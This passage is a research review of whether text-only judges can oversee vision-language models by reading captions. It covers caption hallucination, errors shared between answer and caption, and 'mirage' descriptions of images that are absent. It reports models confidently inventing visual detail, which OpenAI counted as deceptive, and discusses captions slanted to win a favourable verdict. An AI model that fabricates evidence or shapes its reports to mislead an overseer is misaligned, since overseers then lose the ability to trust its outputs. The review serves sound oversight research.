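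| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 |
| Expert medical cases (MedXpertQA) | 41 | 43 |

The figures are rough, partly because one model, GPT-5.5, returned nothing for 79 per cent of the questions without images. The contrast is still large enough to guide the choice of test. On scanned documents, a good caption could raise accuracy greatly. On the microscope questions, even the image adds only three points for these models, so an excellent caption might not raise accuracy at all.

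Benchmark designers can write questions that need the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the base questions correctly with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it. Filtering an existing benchmark for such questions is harder. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that at least one model gets right without the image. Ahmed and colleagues found that this rule would remove 61 per cent of their multiple-choice questions, but that it would remove 70 per cent if five models guessed at random. When questions have few options, the rule removes many of them because a model guessed correctly by luck.

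The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. GPT-5.1 did much worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when it was given the usual question with no mention of the missing image. An experimenter who used only the first prompt would underestimate how well a model can do from the question alone, and might overestimate the gain from a caption.

These studies measure how well models answer questions, and skill at answering without the image doesn't translate directly into skill at judging answers. Suppose a judge can answer 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly without the image, and accepts the model's answer only when it matches its own. The model is right 80 per cent of the time. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the judge accepts 60 per cent of the right answers and about 13 per cent of the wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate is low, but its verdicts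 are right only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for accepting everything.

The model's mistakes and the blind judge's are probably related. A vision-language model that overlooks a detail may guess the most likely answer from the question's wording, and a blind judge will tend to choose the same one. If that happens for half of the wrong answers, the false acceptance rate rises from 13 to at least 50 per cent. The judge is then worst at catching errors that come from not looking at the image, which is where an overseer most needs a second opinion.

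### Changing what the judge reads

The cleanest test of what a judge needs to see used text rather than images. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gave three language-model judges the same outputs with or without the material the outputs were supposed to respect. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about building costs and then replied that the price of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined. A judge that saw only the reply found no fault with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range.

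On a large collection of claims labelled as supported or unsupported by the source, the judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5 to 58.7 per cent without the source and 77.5 to 79.5 per cent with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50 per cent. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the best judge without the source scored almost 19 points lower than the worst judge with it. This fits the indistinguishability argument that a more capable judge still can't recover information it never receives.

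Two of the other conditions correspond loosely to captions by other writers. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues replaced the article with a second correct summary. The judge's balanced accuracy was then 55.2 per cent, no better than the 56.5 per cent it scored with neither text. Placing the second summary beside the article removed 82 per cent of the article's gain in precision. A good summary leaves out many true things, and a judge may treat anything missing from it as an error. An independent caption that doesn't mention the umbrellas could lead a judge to reject a correct answer for the same reason. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

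Giving the judge a plausible document about something else raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free text. This is consistent with the effect of mismatched explanations on judges that could see the image. In both cases, the judge seems to treat any text it is given as evidence about the item it is judging, and then finds that the two conflict.

The most relevant 11 per cent of the source was enough to find 98 per cent as many errors as the full text. A short caption might therefore be enough for a judge if it contained the right details. But the experimenters took those extracts from the real source, whereas the overseen model selects what goes into its own caption, which may be false. The study comes from a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions recorded in advance failed. The difference between judging with and without the source is much better supported than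 the theory behind it.

### Captions in place of images

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether captions can stand in for images, and the result looks very favourable. Their judge decides whether a response treats a blank or unrelated image as though it supported the question. They ran it on 12,000 responses from four versions of one model, first with captions of the images and then with the images. The two verdicts agreed on 97.9 per cent of the responses.

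The task requires very little information from a caption. One question, for example, is where the colon is most prominent. To detect that the model answered it from a blank image or a picture of a building, the judge needs only the type of image the model received. Each caption names that type and the image's main subject in a phrase of at most twelve words, with no findings. The judge also learns whether the image was blank, from the same field as the question or from a different one. To check the stated position of the colon, the judge would need a detail that the captions deliberately omit.

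Agreement was 99.8 per cent for blank images and 95.5 per cent for unrelated images from the same field, such as one chest X-ray in place of another, where more depended on the caption. Ahmed and colleagues did not repeat the test on responses to the correct image, where an overseer has to tell right answers from wrong ones.

An independent captioner, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote the captions without seeing the benchmark's question about the image. A person had checked only 1,063 of the 14,589 captions of actual images, so the test suggests that unreviewed captions can be good enough to identify a subject. It can't show how reliable captions are when the model writing them benefits from a favourable verdict.

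Two verdicts can also agree and both be wrong, since both runs used the same judge model. When people labelled 420 responses from an earlier stage of the study, they agreed with only about 60 per cent of the failures that the caption-reading judge reported.

*SMMBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents use evidence scattered over text, images and other sources, similarly replaces images with captions when models answer questions. Models did somewhat worse with captions than with the original images, but much better than when they lost the textual evidence. The caption condition kept all of that textual evidence, which accounts for a large share of performance. Isolating the captions' contribution therefore requires a comparison with the condition that has the text but no images, which corresponds to the no-caption baseline.

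### One set of captions, opposite verdicts

In a separate and much smaller study, *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) tested three ways to check statements about a ten-minute cartoon. A language model answered 12 questions with 40 statements, each citing a moment in the film. Some questions had false premises, such as asking for the colour of a car that isn't in the film.

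In the first design, a small vision-language model was given the cited frame and the statement, and judged whether the frame supported the statement. It approved all 40 statements, including the one that the car is blue. In the second, the same model captioned the frame without the statement, and a text-only language model compared the caption with the statement. With a strict prompt, the language model rejected all 40 statements, in one case because the caption used "squirrel character" and the statement used "squirrel". With a prompt that allowed for paraphrase, it accepted all 40.

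A judge that always accepts or always rejects ignores the differences between captions. It would give the same verdicts with no caption, so the gain is zero by construction. Withholding the statement from the captioner kept the captioner from slanting the description, but the judge still could not compare two short texts reliably. The judge had only three billion parameters, and a stronger model might well do better. Each condition should be repeated with several prompts, because a change in the prompt's wording can have a larger effect than the caption.

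The third design replaced the judge with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. This model rejected 11 of the 14 statements that came from questions with false premises and none of the 19 that came from factual questions. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the answering model worked only from captions of the film, written by the same vision-language model that wrote the new ones. If that vision-language model mistook a rabbit for a squirrel both times, a false statement about a squirrel would pass. The paper also reports two overall rejection rates for this design, 68 and 30 per cent, and only the second fits its detailed counts.

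### Comparing two captioners

An overseer without the image might instead compare descriptions by two models. Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Theia* for 100,000 photographs of disasters and accidents. Two models from the Qwen3.5 family captioned each photograph, and a third, which was not given the photograph, scored how well the captions agreed. The average score was 78.65 out of 100.

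The prompt instructs the judge not to decide which captioner is right, and one example shows why it could not. One model described a pleasure boat partly under dark water, while the other correctly described the wreck of a military aircraft on flat ground. Both captions are detailed and consistent, so a reader has no way to choose between them. An overseer could still use a low agreement score to flag this photograph for a person to check. A high score is harder to interpret, since two models from one family may misread an image in the same way.

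Giano and colleagues also had the judge check the captions against human labels for the photographs, such as the type of incident. When the judge found an incident in a caption, the label matched 77.6 per cent of the time, but the judge found only 46.0 per cent of the labelled incidents. Some of the labels were inconsistent. Even so, two captioners can agree closely on what is in a picture while both leave out the fact that matters to the overseer.

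### Judges that can see the image

A caption could give judges higher accuracy than the image does, because judges make many mistakes even when they can see the image. In Cai and colleagues' study, judges who had the image and saw no explanation that could mislead them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers about images, for example by changing a red car to a blue one or moving a book from under a table to the top of it. People checked that each change should lower the score. Four leading models then scored the answers with access to the images. When they scored one answer at a time, between 24.6 and 47.6 per cent of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model and the prompt. When they compared the good and faulty answers side by side, they failed to prefer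 the good one in 11.6 to 22.8 per cent of cases.

A judge may change its score without having detected the error. Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should have left the score alone. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 68 per cent of the errors but also for 57 per cent of the harmless changes, so much of its apparent sensitivity to errors may be noise. Comparing answers side by side detected errors better but was less reliable at rating equally good answers as equal. It also requires a second version of the answer, which an overseer checking a single answer usually doesn't have.

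Adding an image can also change verdicts in the wrong direction. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges labelled sentences that have both a figurative and a literal sense, first from the text alone and then with an image of one sense. If a judge ignored the image, about half of its changed labels should have moved towards the sense shown. The share was below 40 per cent for six judges and above 50 per cent for only one. So the number of verdicts that change when a judge gets an image or a caption is a poor measure of how much it learned.

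A text-only judge with a careful independent caption could therefore be more accurate than a sighted judge that misreads the image. The experimenter can't detect this by measuring agreement between the two, because every case where the text-only judge is right and the sighted one is wrong counts as a disagreement. The experimenter needs answers that people have checked against the images for at least a sample of cases in all six conditions.

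## Invented and missing detail, and whether readers notice

Models make mistakes in captions even when nothing rewards them for it. They may describe a dog in a boat that is not there, or leave out umbrellas that are in the image. A text-only judge will encounter these errors even when the overseen model is not trying to persuade it.

### Counting what a caption gets wrong and what it leaves out

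The simplest method compares lists of objects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Image Captioning Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, use two measures from a benchmark called AMBER. If $R$ is the set of objects that the caption mentions and $A$ the set of objects known to be in the image, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

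CHAIR is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image, so one minus CHAIR is the caption's precision. Cover is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

Suppose the list for the boat photograph has eight entries: boat, passengers, canal, brick wall, hedge, rope, black umbrella and blue umbrella. A caption mentions the boat, the passengers, the canal, the wall and a dog. Four of its five objects are on the list, so its precision is 80 per cent. Those four are half of the eight listed objects, so its coverage is 50 per cent.

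A second caption drops the dog and adds both umbrellas. Its precision is 100 per cent and its coverage 75 per cent, even if it puts the blue umbrella at the wrong end of the boat. Object checks ignore position, which is all the umbrella question is about. Zhao and colleagues leave out errors about attributes and relations, partly because too few benchmarks test for them.

Checking a caption claim by claim catches errors such as a misplaced umbrella. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives a model the image, a reference description and a list of propositions, and the model marks each proposition true or false. If a caption makes ten claims and one misplaces the umbrella, its precision is 90 per cent. The result depends on how accurately the model reads the image, which is a weakness because Khan and colleagues found that leading models, when shown the image, often gave a faulty answer the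 same score as a correct one.

A checker that relies mainly on a reference description can make a different mistake, which is to count accurate details as inventions. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a study of detailed descriptions of sound and video, points out that a model may report something real that the reference omits. The checker would then penalize the most observant captioner most.

The third method is closest to what a text-only judge does. Someone writes questions about the image, and a language model tries to answer them from the caption alone. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, the model must choose "I don't know" if the caption doesn't contain the answer, and must not use its own knowledge or hints in the question. This helps to separate the two kinds of fault, because "I don't know" usually means that a detail is missing, while a wrong choice suggests that the caption is false or unclear,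 or that the model made a mistake. The model may still guess despite these instructions, so the experimenter should also run the questions without the caption.

*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses questions of this kind to look for invented objects. GPT-4o reads the caption and decides whether particular objects are in the picture. Some of the absent objects it is asked about are random, some are common across the image collection, and some often appear alongside things that are in the picture. A life jacket would be a good absent object to ask about for the boat, because a captioner might add one just because the two often appear together. The test also needs questions about objects that are present, because a reader who answers "no" to anything the caption doesn't mention would get every absent object right even if the caption were blank.

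*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) discusses a ready-made judge that is given one real object, such as a stain or an arch, and checks whether the caption mentions it. The resulting coverage score measures how many real objects the caption includes, but not how many it invents. Anyone who read these scores as hallucination rates would favour wordy models, which mention more of everything. For example, a caption that names seven of eight listed objects and invents five others has a coverage of 88 per cent but a precision of only 58 per cent.

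### How often captions go wrong

Two models from 2023 serve as a historical baseline. Zhao and colleagues asked both to describe 1,004 images, then repeated the test with a method that adjusts a few of the model's parameters for each image. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mentioned objects that were invented | Captions with at least one invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
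| InstructBLIP 7B | 8.8 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| InstructBLIP 7B, adjusted | 6.5 | 31.6 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA 7B | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA 7B, adjusted | 6.7 | 30.8 | 49.9 |

The models left out objects much more often than they invented them. They omitted about half of the listed objects, while fewer than one in ten of the objects they mentioned were invented.

The inventions were also often plausible. For each image, AMBER has a separate list of objects that people would tend to imagine there. Objects on that list made up 4.4 per cent of everything InstructBLIP mentioned and 4.2 per cent for LLaVA, roughly half of all the invented objects. A judge who relies on a sense of what belongs in a scene would expect the same objects and let them through.

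No single error rate describes the models of 2025 and 2026, because the rate depends on caption length, the kind of picture and what the checker counts. These models see far better than LLaVA 7B, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to them. Newer work shows that a model can see an image well but describe it much less well in a caption. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests captions by having a language model answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions from the captions alone. There are about 50 questions per image, and the images cover natural scenes, documents, products for sale and scenes for robots. Models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, where they answer questions with the image in view, scored up to 32 per cent lower on how useful their captions were.

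Captions often omit details that the model detected. If asked, the model could have reported an umbrella, for example, but one paragraph can't cover the answers to fifty possible questions. When a caption was written before the question, the omission of a detail is therefore weak evidence against an answer that mentions that detail, even if the model's perception is excellent.

Efforts to reduce invention can make omission worse. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that most of them improve precision but noticeably reduce coverage. That finding supports the case for the rival method the paper proposes. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports the same for captioners trained on a single overall score, which learned to invent less but also to say less. The adjusted InstructBLIP improved on both counts,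 so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

A captioner that leaves out uncertain details isn't clearly better for a text-only judge than one that guesses. Suppose the answer to a question about a canal photo depends on a blue umbrella that is hard to make out. A cautious captioner will leave the umbrella out, which avoids a false statement but also means the judge can't use the caption to check the answer.

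Published rates also don't measure quite what the judge needs to know. If each claim in a caption is right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are unrelated, a caption with ten claims has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error, though the judge usually needs only the one claim that settles the question. But that claim isn't typical, because the judge most needs it to be right when the model's answer is wrong, which is when the model is most likely to have misread the picture.

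### When the answer and the caption share a mistake

Suppose a model is asked which year had higher sales in a bar chart with one bar for 2023 and one for 2024. The right answer is 2024, but the model reads the legend backwards, answers "2023" and writes a caption saying the 2023 bar is taller. The caption agrees with the answer because both came from the same misreading.

Suppose the model reads the chart correctly but then reasons incorrectly. Its caption gives sales of 40 in 2023 and 55 in 2024, but it answers "2023" when asked which year had higher sales. A judge can catch this by comparing the two numbers in the caption. Text-only judges are therefore in a decent position to catch reasoning errors, provided that the caption gives the facts the model reasoned from, but the same isn't true of perception errors.

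A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Consider a judge that accepts an answer when the caption agrees with it and rejects it otherwise, and suppose that the caption always mentions the decisive detail. With only two possible answers, a correct caption supports every right answer and contradicts every wrong one, so the judge's verdict is right. An incorrect caption does the reverse, and the verdict is wrong. The judge's accuracy is therefore exactly the caption's accuracy on the decisive detail:

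$$\text{accuracy of the judge} = P(\text{caption right on the decisive detail}).$$

This holds however the two sets of errors are related. It also means that following the caption is better than accepting every answer only if the caption is right more often than the answer. There is no obvious reason why a model would describe a chart more accurately than it answers a question about it, unless the question also requires reasoning.

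The relation between the errors does affect how strong agreement is as evidence. In the next table, 80 of the model's 100 answers are right, and 80 of its captions are right about the decisive detail.

| How the errors are related | Both right | Only the answer wrong | Only the caption wrong | Both wrong | Share of agreeing answers that are right | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
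| Unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 94% | 20% |
| Mostly shared | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 83% | 80% |
| Entirely shared | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 100% |

The judge is right 80 per cent of the time in every row. Agreement raises its confidence in an answer from 80 to 94 per cent when errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 80 per cent when errors are entirely shared, because agreement is then certain in advance.

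The difference grows with the number of possible answers. On a chart with five bars, two unrelated misreadings give the same wrong bar only about a quarter of the time, so when independent readings agree, they are right 64 times out of 65. A shared misreading gives the same wrong bar in both places, so extra bars don't help expose it.

A model can get an excellent score on a caption benchmark even if its captions usually repeat the mistakes in its wrong answers. Suppose that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, with correct captions, and that 8 of its 10 wrong answers come with a caption that contains the same mistake. Only 8 per cent of the captions are wrong on the decisive detail, but a judge that relies on them will accept 80 per cent of the wrong answers. To measure this in a real model, an experimenter would have to collect its wrong answers, have people check the captions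 against the images, and count how often the caption repeats the error.

Self-written captions are likely to share many errors with the model's answers, because both texts depend on the same image encoder and a model that writes the caption after the answer can see its answer. An independent captioner removes the second cause and may weaken the first, depending on how closely the two models are related. An overseer can also ask for a caption that separates reading from reasoning, such as one that lists the value of every bar. This won't help when the legend is read backwards, but it will make an arithmetic error visible that a phrase like "sales were higher in 2023" would obscure.

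### Descriptions of images that were never there

In the extreme case, the model is given no image, and every visual detail it writes is invented. OpenAI tested several of its models this way by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measuring how often the models answered anyway. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time.

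According to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI removed important content, including images, from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The improvement did not last through the next two versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for strict prompts, which dictate the form of the output (for instance, "Only output an integer"), and lenient prompts, which leave room for an explanation. The figures are the percentages of responses that OpenAI counted as deceptive, all for the versions that reason before answering.

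| Model | Strict prompts | Lenient prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to GPT-5.2 following format instructions more closely, since a model told to output only an integer can't report a missing chart without disobeying. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points on lenient prompts. The August figure of 9 per cent can't safely be compared with these, because OpenAI gave a single number then and may have worded the prompts differently. Over the same period, OpenAI found that deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7 per cent of responses for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, so the missing-image result is weak evidence about the model's general honesty.

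In text-only oversight, a form with one field for the caption and one for the answer is a strict output format. If an image fails to load, the model may still fill in both fields, and the judge will have no way to tell. The form should at least include a field where the model can report that it has no usable image.

Asadi and colleagues, who also studied benchmark scores without images, call a confident description of an absent image a "mirage", as distinct from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it has been given. They asked models 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, without attaching an image or telling the models that it was missing. On average, the frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time.

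The descriptions that models write without an image are very specific. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney, with glomeruli and tubules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between such descriptions and those that models write when they can see an image.

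Mirages became more frequent when the system prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Most models then answered confidently 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The instruction seems to make models respond as if there were visual evidence. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces, but merely mentioning an attachment brought them back.

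The 60 per cent is probably somewhat too high as a rate of invented descriptions. GPT-5 scored the responses and was instructed to look for any admission that the image was missing or any sign of uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage, including confident answers that described nothing. The gap between this result and OpenAI's 9 per cent for GPT-5 is still large. One likely reason is that the questions differ so much, since a model that has learned to detect a missing chart may not detect a missing newspaper.

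Asadi and colleagues found that when the models justified their answers, they seldom mentioned the clues they had used in the question. Instead, they would "describe an image from which the chosen answer would result". This is the most telling observation for the problem of shared errors, because the description followed either from the answer or from the same guess, so it could not serve as a check. If the guess was right, a judge would have accepted a correct answer based on a picture that did not exist.

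The invented findings also leaned toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image without supplying the image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered it. Ahmed and colleagues, who train models to decline to answer when the image is missing or wrong, suggest this happens because a model without an image answers as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question, and people tend to collect and ask about noteworthy images.

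None of this shows how often a model ignores an image it has been given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tries to identify such cases by comparing the response with the image, $M(x, q)$, to the response without it, $M(\varnothing, q)$, and labeling the first as a mirage or not. The label is a stand-in, because the output alone doesn't reveal whether the model used the image. A model may examine a photograph of a beach and report a blue sky, then report the same blue sky when the photograph is removed. The study then tests whether the model's internal activations, which a developer can read but a text-only judge can't, predict the label.

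A judge could make a rougher version of the comparison without seeing the image, by having someone rerun the model several times with the image removed and checking whether the captions change. Asadi and colleagues suggest this as a diagnostic, because a model whose outputs stay the same without the image isn't basing them on it. They report that in a companion study of heart images, a system built around such comparisons and rephrased questions reduced the mirage rate to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy.

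Asking the same question repeatedly can also expose invention directly, at least when many answers are plausible. Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish when asked what language a missing newspaper was in, and the same model on a lower thinking setting answered Chinese. Neither method does much to catch the backwards legend. That model did use the chart, so its caption would change if the chart were removed, and it may well misread the legend the same way every time.

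### What blind readers do with captions they cannot check

Blind and low-vision people have used machine-written captions for about a decade, and they face a version of the judge's problem every day. In the first of two studies reported in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) observed and interviewed six blind or visually impaired people. They trusted the captions a great deal. When a caption didn't fit its post, they tended to invent details to reconcile the two rather than conclude that the caption was wrong.

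The second study, an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, varied the wording of the captions. Wording that stressed the chance of error made participants more likely to blame a mismatch on a wrong caption, while wording that stressed the chance of being correct led them to assume that some detail was missing. This result is useful for writing instructions for judges, human or not. But such a warning applies equally to every caption, so it doesn't help the reader find the false one unless something in the context conflicts with it.

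Captions have improved a lot since 2017, but users don't seem to trust them more. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People*, had 16 people use a description app for two weeks and keep a diary. On average, they rated their satisfaction below 3 out of 5 and their trust at about 2.4 out of 4. Such ratings measure trust in descriptions overall, not whether people trusted accurate descriptions more than inaccurate ones.

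*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 blind people to describe how they check an app's output. They experimented with the app to learn how it behaves, used touch and other non-visual skills, compared its results with another device's, and decided when to ask a sighted person. Most of these methods get information from somewhere other than the caption. In the terms of the earlier theory, these users built an independent check because reading the caption more carefully wasn't enough.

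Another approach gives the reader several captions to compare. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that collects several model responses about one image and shows where they differ. In their study, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified nearly five times as many unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description. This is encouraging for text-only oversight because the participants relied only on text. However, the method finds errors that vary from one response to the next. If every response contains the same misreading, the tool will show agreement, and the reader may become more confident than before.

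These users are mostly better placed than an overseer. Nobody is deciding whether to accept the app's answers, and nothing rewards it for a description that supports one answer over another. The users also know a good deal about the scene, since they are often standing in it. Someone who asks which tin is the soup can shake it, open it or ask a neighbour, and will find out when they use it anyway. An overseer reviewing a thousand answers about strangers' photographs can't inspect what was photographed.

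The studies are therefore better evidence that overseers will miss errors than that they will catch them. If people with context, experience and a personal stake explain away a caption that doesn't fit, a language model or a hurried reviewer may well do the same with less information. When blind users catch an error by touch or by asking a friend, that doesn't suggest that an overseer with only the caption would have caught it. Unlike these users, though, an overseer can test the captioner beforehand on a few hundred images whose contents someone has checked.

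## Captions shaped by context, by the answer or by an aim to mislead

A photograph shows a bowl of soup with a fork in it, but the model's caption mentions a spoon. The model may have misread the picture. It may also have taken the spoon from text that came with the picture, written the caption to fit an answer it had already given, or misled the reader because it stood to gain from doing so. The caption reads the same in every case, so a text-only judge can't tell which one caused the error.

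If a caption mentions a spoon that isn't in the photograph, an experimenter can look for the cause by keeping the photograph and changing one other thing at a time. If the spoon disappears from the caption when the accompanying text is removed, the text caused it. If it disappears when the model writes the caption before answering, the answer caused it. If it disappears when the model is no longer rewarded for having its answer accepted, the reward caused it. A spoon that remains after all these changes is a plain error. Because models vary from run to run, the comparison needs many photographs. It measures how often each cause affects a model's captions, but can't establish what caused the error in a single caption.

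### False text beside a strange picture

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* varies the text that accompanies an image. Its main test uses 499 computer-generated images that defy common sense. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer that the image supports and a false sentence describing the scene one would expect. One image shows salt with coffee, the question is about the sweetener and the false sentence mentions sugar. When given both the image and the sentence, GPT-5.1 answered "sugar".

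In the Joint condition, the model gets the image, the question and the false text in one prompt, with an instruction to prefer the image if the text conflicts with it. The other conditions begin with a "witness", a separate call to the same model that describes the image with the question in mind. In Witness-Only, the witness never gets the false text, and its description counts as the answer. The full method, System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA), adds a second call, the arbiter, which gets the question, the false text and the witness's description and gives the final answer. Leaky Witness uses the same two calls, but the witness gets the false text too.

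The table gives accuracy in per cent on the strange images. In the Image only and Witness-Only columns, the model never receives the false text.

| Model | Image only | Joint | Witness-Only | Leaky Witness | S2VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
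| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

The difference between the last two columns is the gain from keeping the text from the witness. GPT-5.1 gained 20.5 points, four other models gained between 3.5 and 8.2, and Kimi-K2.5 lost 5.2. These differences probably overstate the effect of exposure alone, because the leaky witness's prompt also suggested using the text to identify objects.

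The arbiter contributes more than the isolation does. It raises GPT-5.1's accuracy by 34.5 points over Witness-Only, although it never receives the image. Part of the gain comes from turning the witness's description into an answer. For example, when asked about an ancient warrior's object, Kimi-K2.5's witness correctly reported an electric guitar but also listed the usual spears, swords and shields. The arbiter reduced this to "electric guitar".

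The wording of the questions probably explains another part. One question is "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?", and the benchmark counts "fork" as right because the image shows a fork. A model that answers "spoon" may have recognised the fork but interpreted "typically" literally. The arbiter's prompt includes an instruction to answer for this image and not for what is typical, while the Joint prompt only specifies which source to prefer in a conflict. Some of the jump from 7.9 to 84.2 per cent may therefore come from clarifying what the question means.

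The same ambiguity affects the study's measure of how often models follow false text. GPT-5.1's answers agreed with the text in 92.0 per cent of Joint cases and 8.4 per cent of S2VA cases. But the false text always supports the commonsense answer, so a model that answers "spoon" by default counts as following it. GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3 per cent with no text, so most of its errors occurred even without the false text. The other five models scored higher with false text than with the image alone, perhaps because only the Joint prompt included an instruction to prioritise the image.

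A second set of 499 ordinary photographs gives clearer evidence that text can change an answer. The false text in this set contradicts common sense as well as the image, so prior expectations can't explain why a model agrees with it. GPT-5.1's score fell from 64.0 per cent without text to 39.1 per cent with the false text.

The source of the false sentences also affects the scores. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 per cent in the Joint condition and 85.0 per cent with S2VA, but the other three models in this check scored higher with Joint than with S2VA. The check had no Leaky Witness condition, so the 20.5-point result comes from only one generator's sentences.

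Misleading text can also come from the user. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) finds that models accept a user's wrong suggestion more often when given an image than when given a written description that contains the right answer. They also accept it more often as the image's resolution falls. If the same is true when models write captions, outside text will slant the captions most when the image is hardest to make out, which is also when a judge is most likely to need them.

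### What a question-blind caption gains and loses

In these experiments, the witness sees the question but not the outside text when it writes its caption. The study therefore doesn't test captions written without knowing what the judge will be asked.

It supports the general idea that an overseer can remove a slant by keeping its source away from the writer. The arbiter reads only text, and the caption it reads is written by the same model. When the witness was isolated, the arbiter answered 84.2 per cent of GPT-5.1's strange cases correctly. However, the witness was not rewarded for being believed, and the arbiter was told to trust a confident witness over the text. The result therefore provides little evidence about a witness that gains from the verdict.

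The witness also had to state its confidence between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simulation used the arbiter's answer only when this confidence reached a threshold, and the Joint answer otherwise. Accuracy barely changed for any threshold up to 0.85 because the witness nearly always reported high confidence, so an overseer could hardly use the score to identify bad captions.

Isolating the witness can lead to wrong answers even when it knows the question. Qwen3-Instruct correctly named a burlap sack in the Joint condition, but under S2VA it answered "thick, reddish-brown fur". It also described a rabbit-shaped tag as rectangular or square, and reported no tool where the image had a screwdriver. For this model, the text seems to have served as a hint about what to look for.

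A caption writer who doesn't know the question will leave out more of what is needed to answer it. "A bowl of tomato soup on a wooden table" may be accurate and still omit the fork. In the *VisIT-Bench* experiment, general captions supported far fewer correct responses than captions written with knowledge of the instruction, though the two kinds of caption also had different writers.

A simple model shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$, at least one half. A question-blind caption mentions the decisive detail with probability $k$, always correctly, and the judge accepts the answer if the caption is silent. The judge then errs only when the answer is wrong and the detail is missing:

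$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{blind}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-k).$$

A caption written with the question in view always mentions the detail, but for a share $s$ of wrong answers it misstates the detail so that it supports the answer:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{aware}} = 1 - (1-p)\,s.$$

The question-blind caption is better when $s > 1-k$. If it mentions the decisive detail 30 per cent of the time, withholding the question helps only when the model would otherwise slant its captions for more than 70 per cent of its wrong answers. For a chart with five labelled bars, a full description can include everything, so $k$ may be close to 1 and withholding the question loses almost no relevant detail.

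The formula assumes that withholding the question removes every slant. Withholding it won't remove a misreading that affects both the caption and the answer, and in that case the blind caption does worse than the formula suggests.

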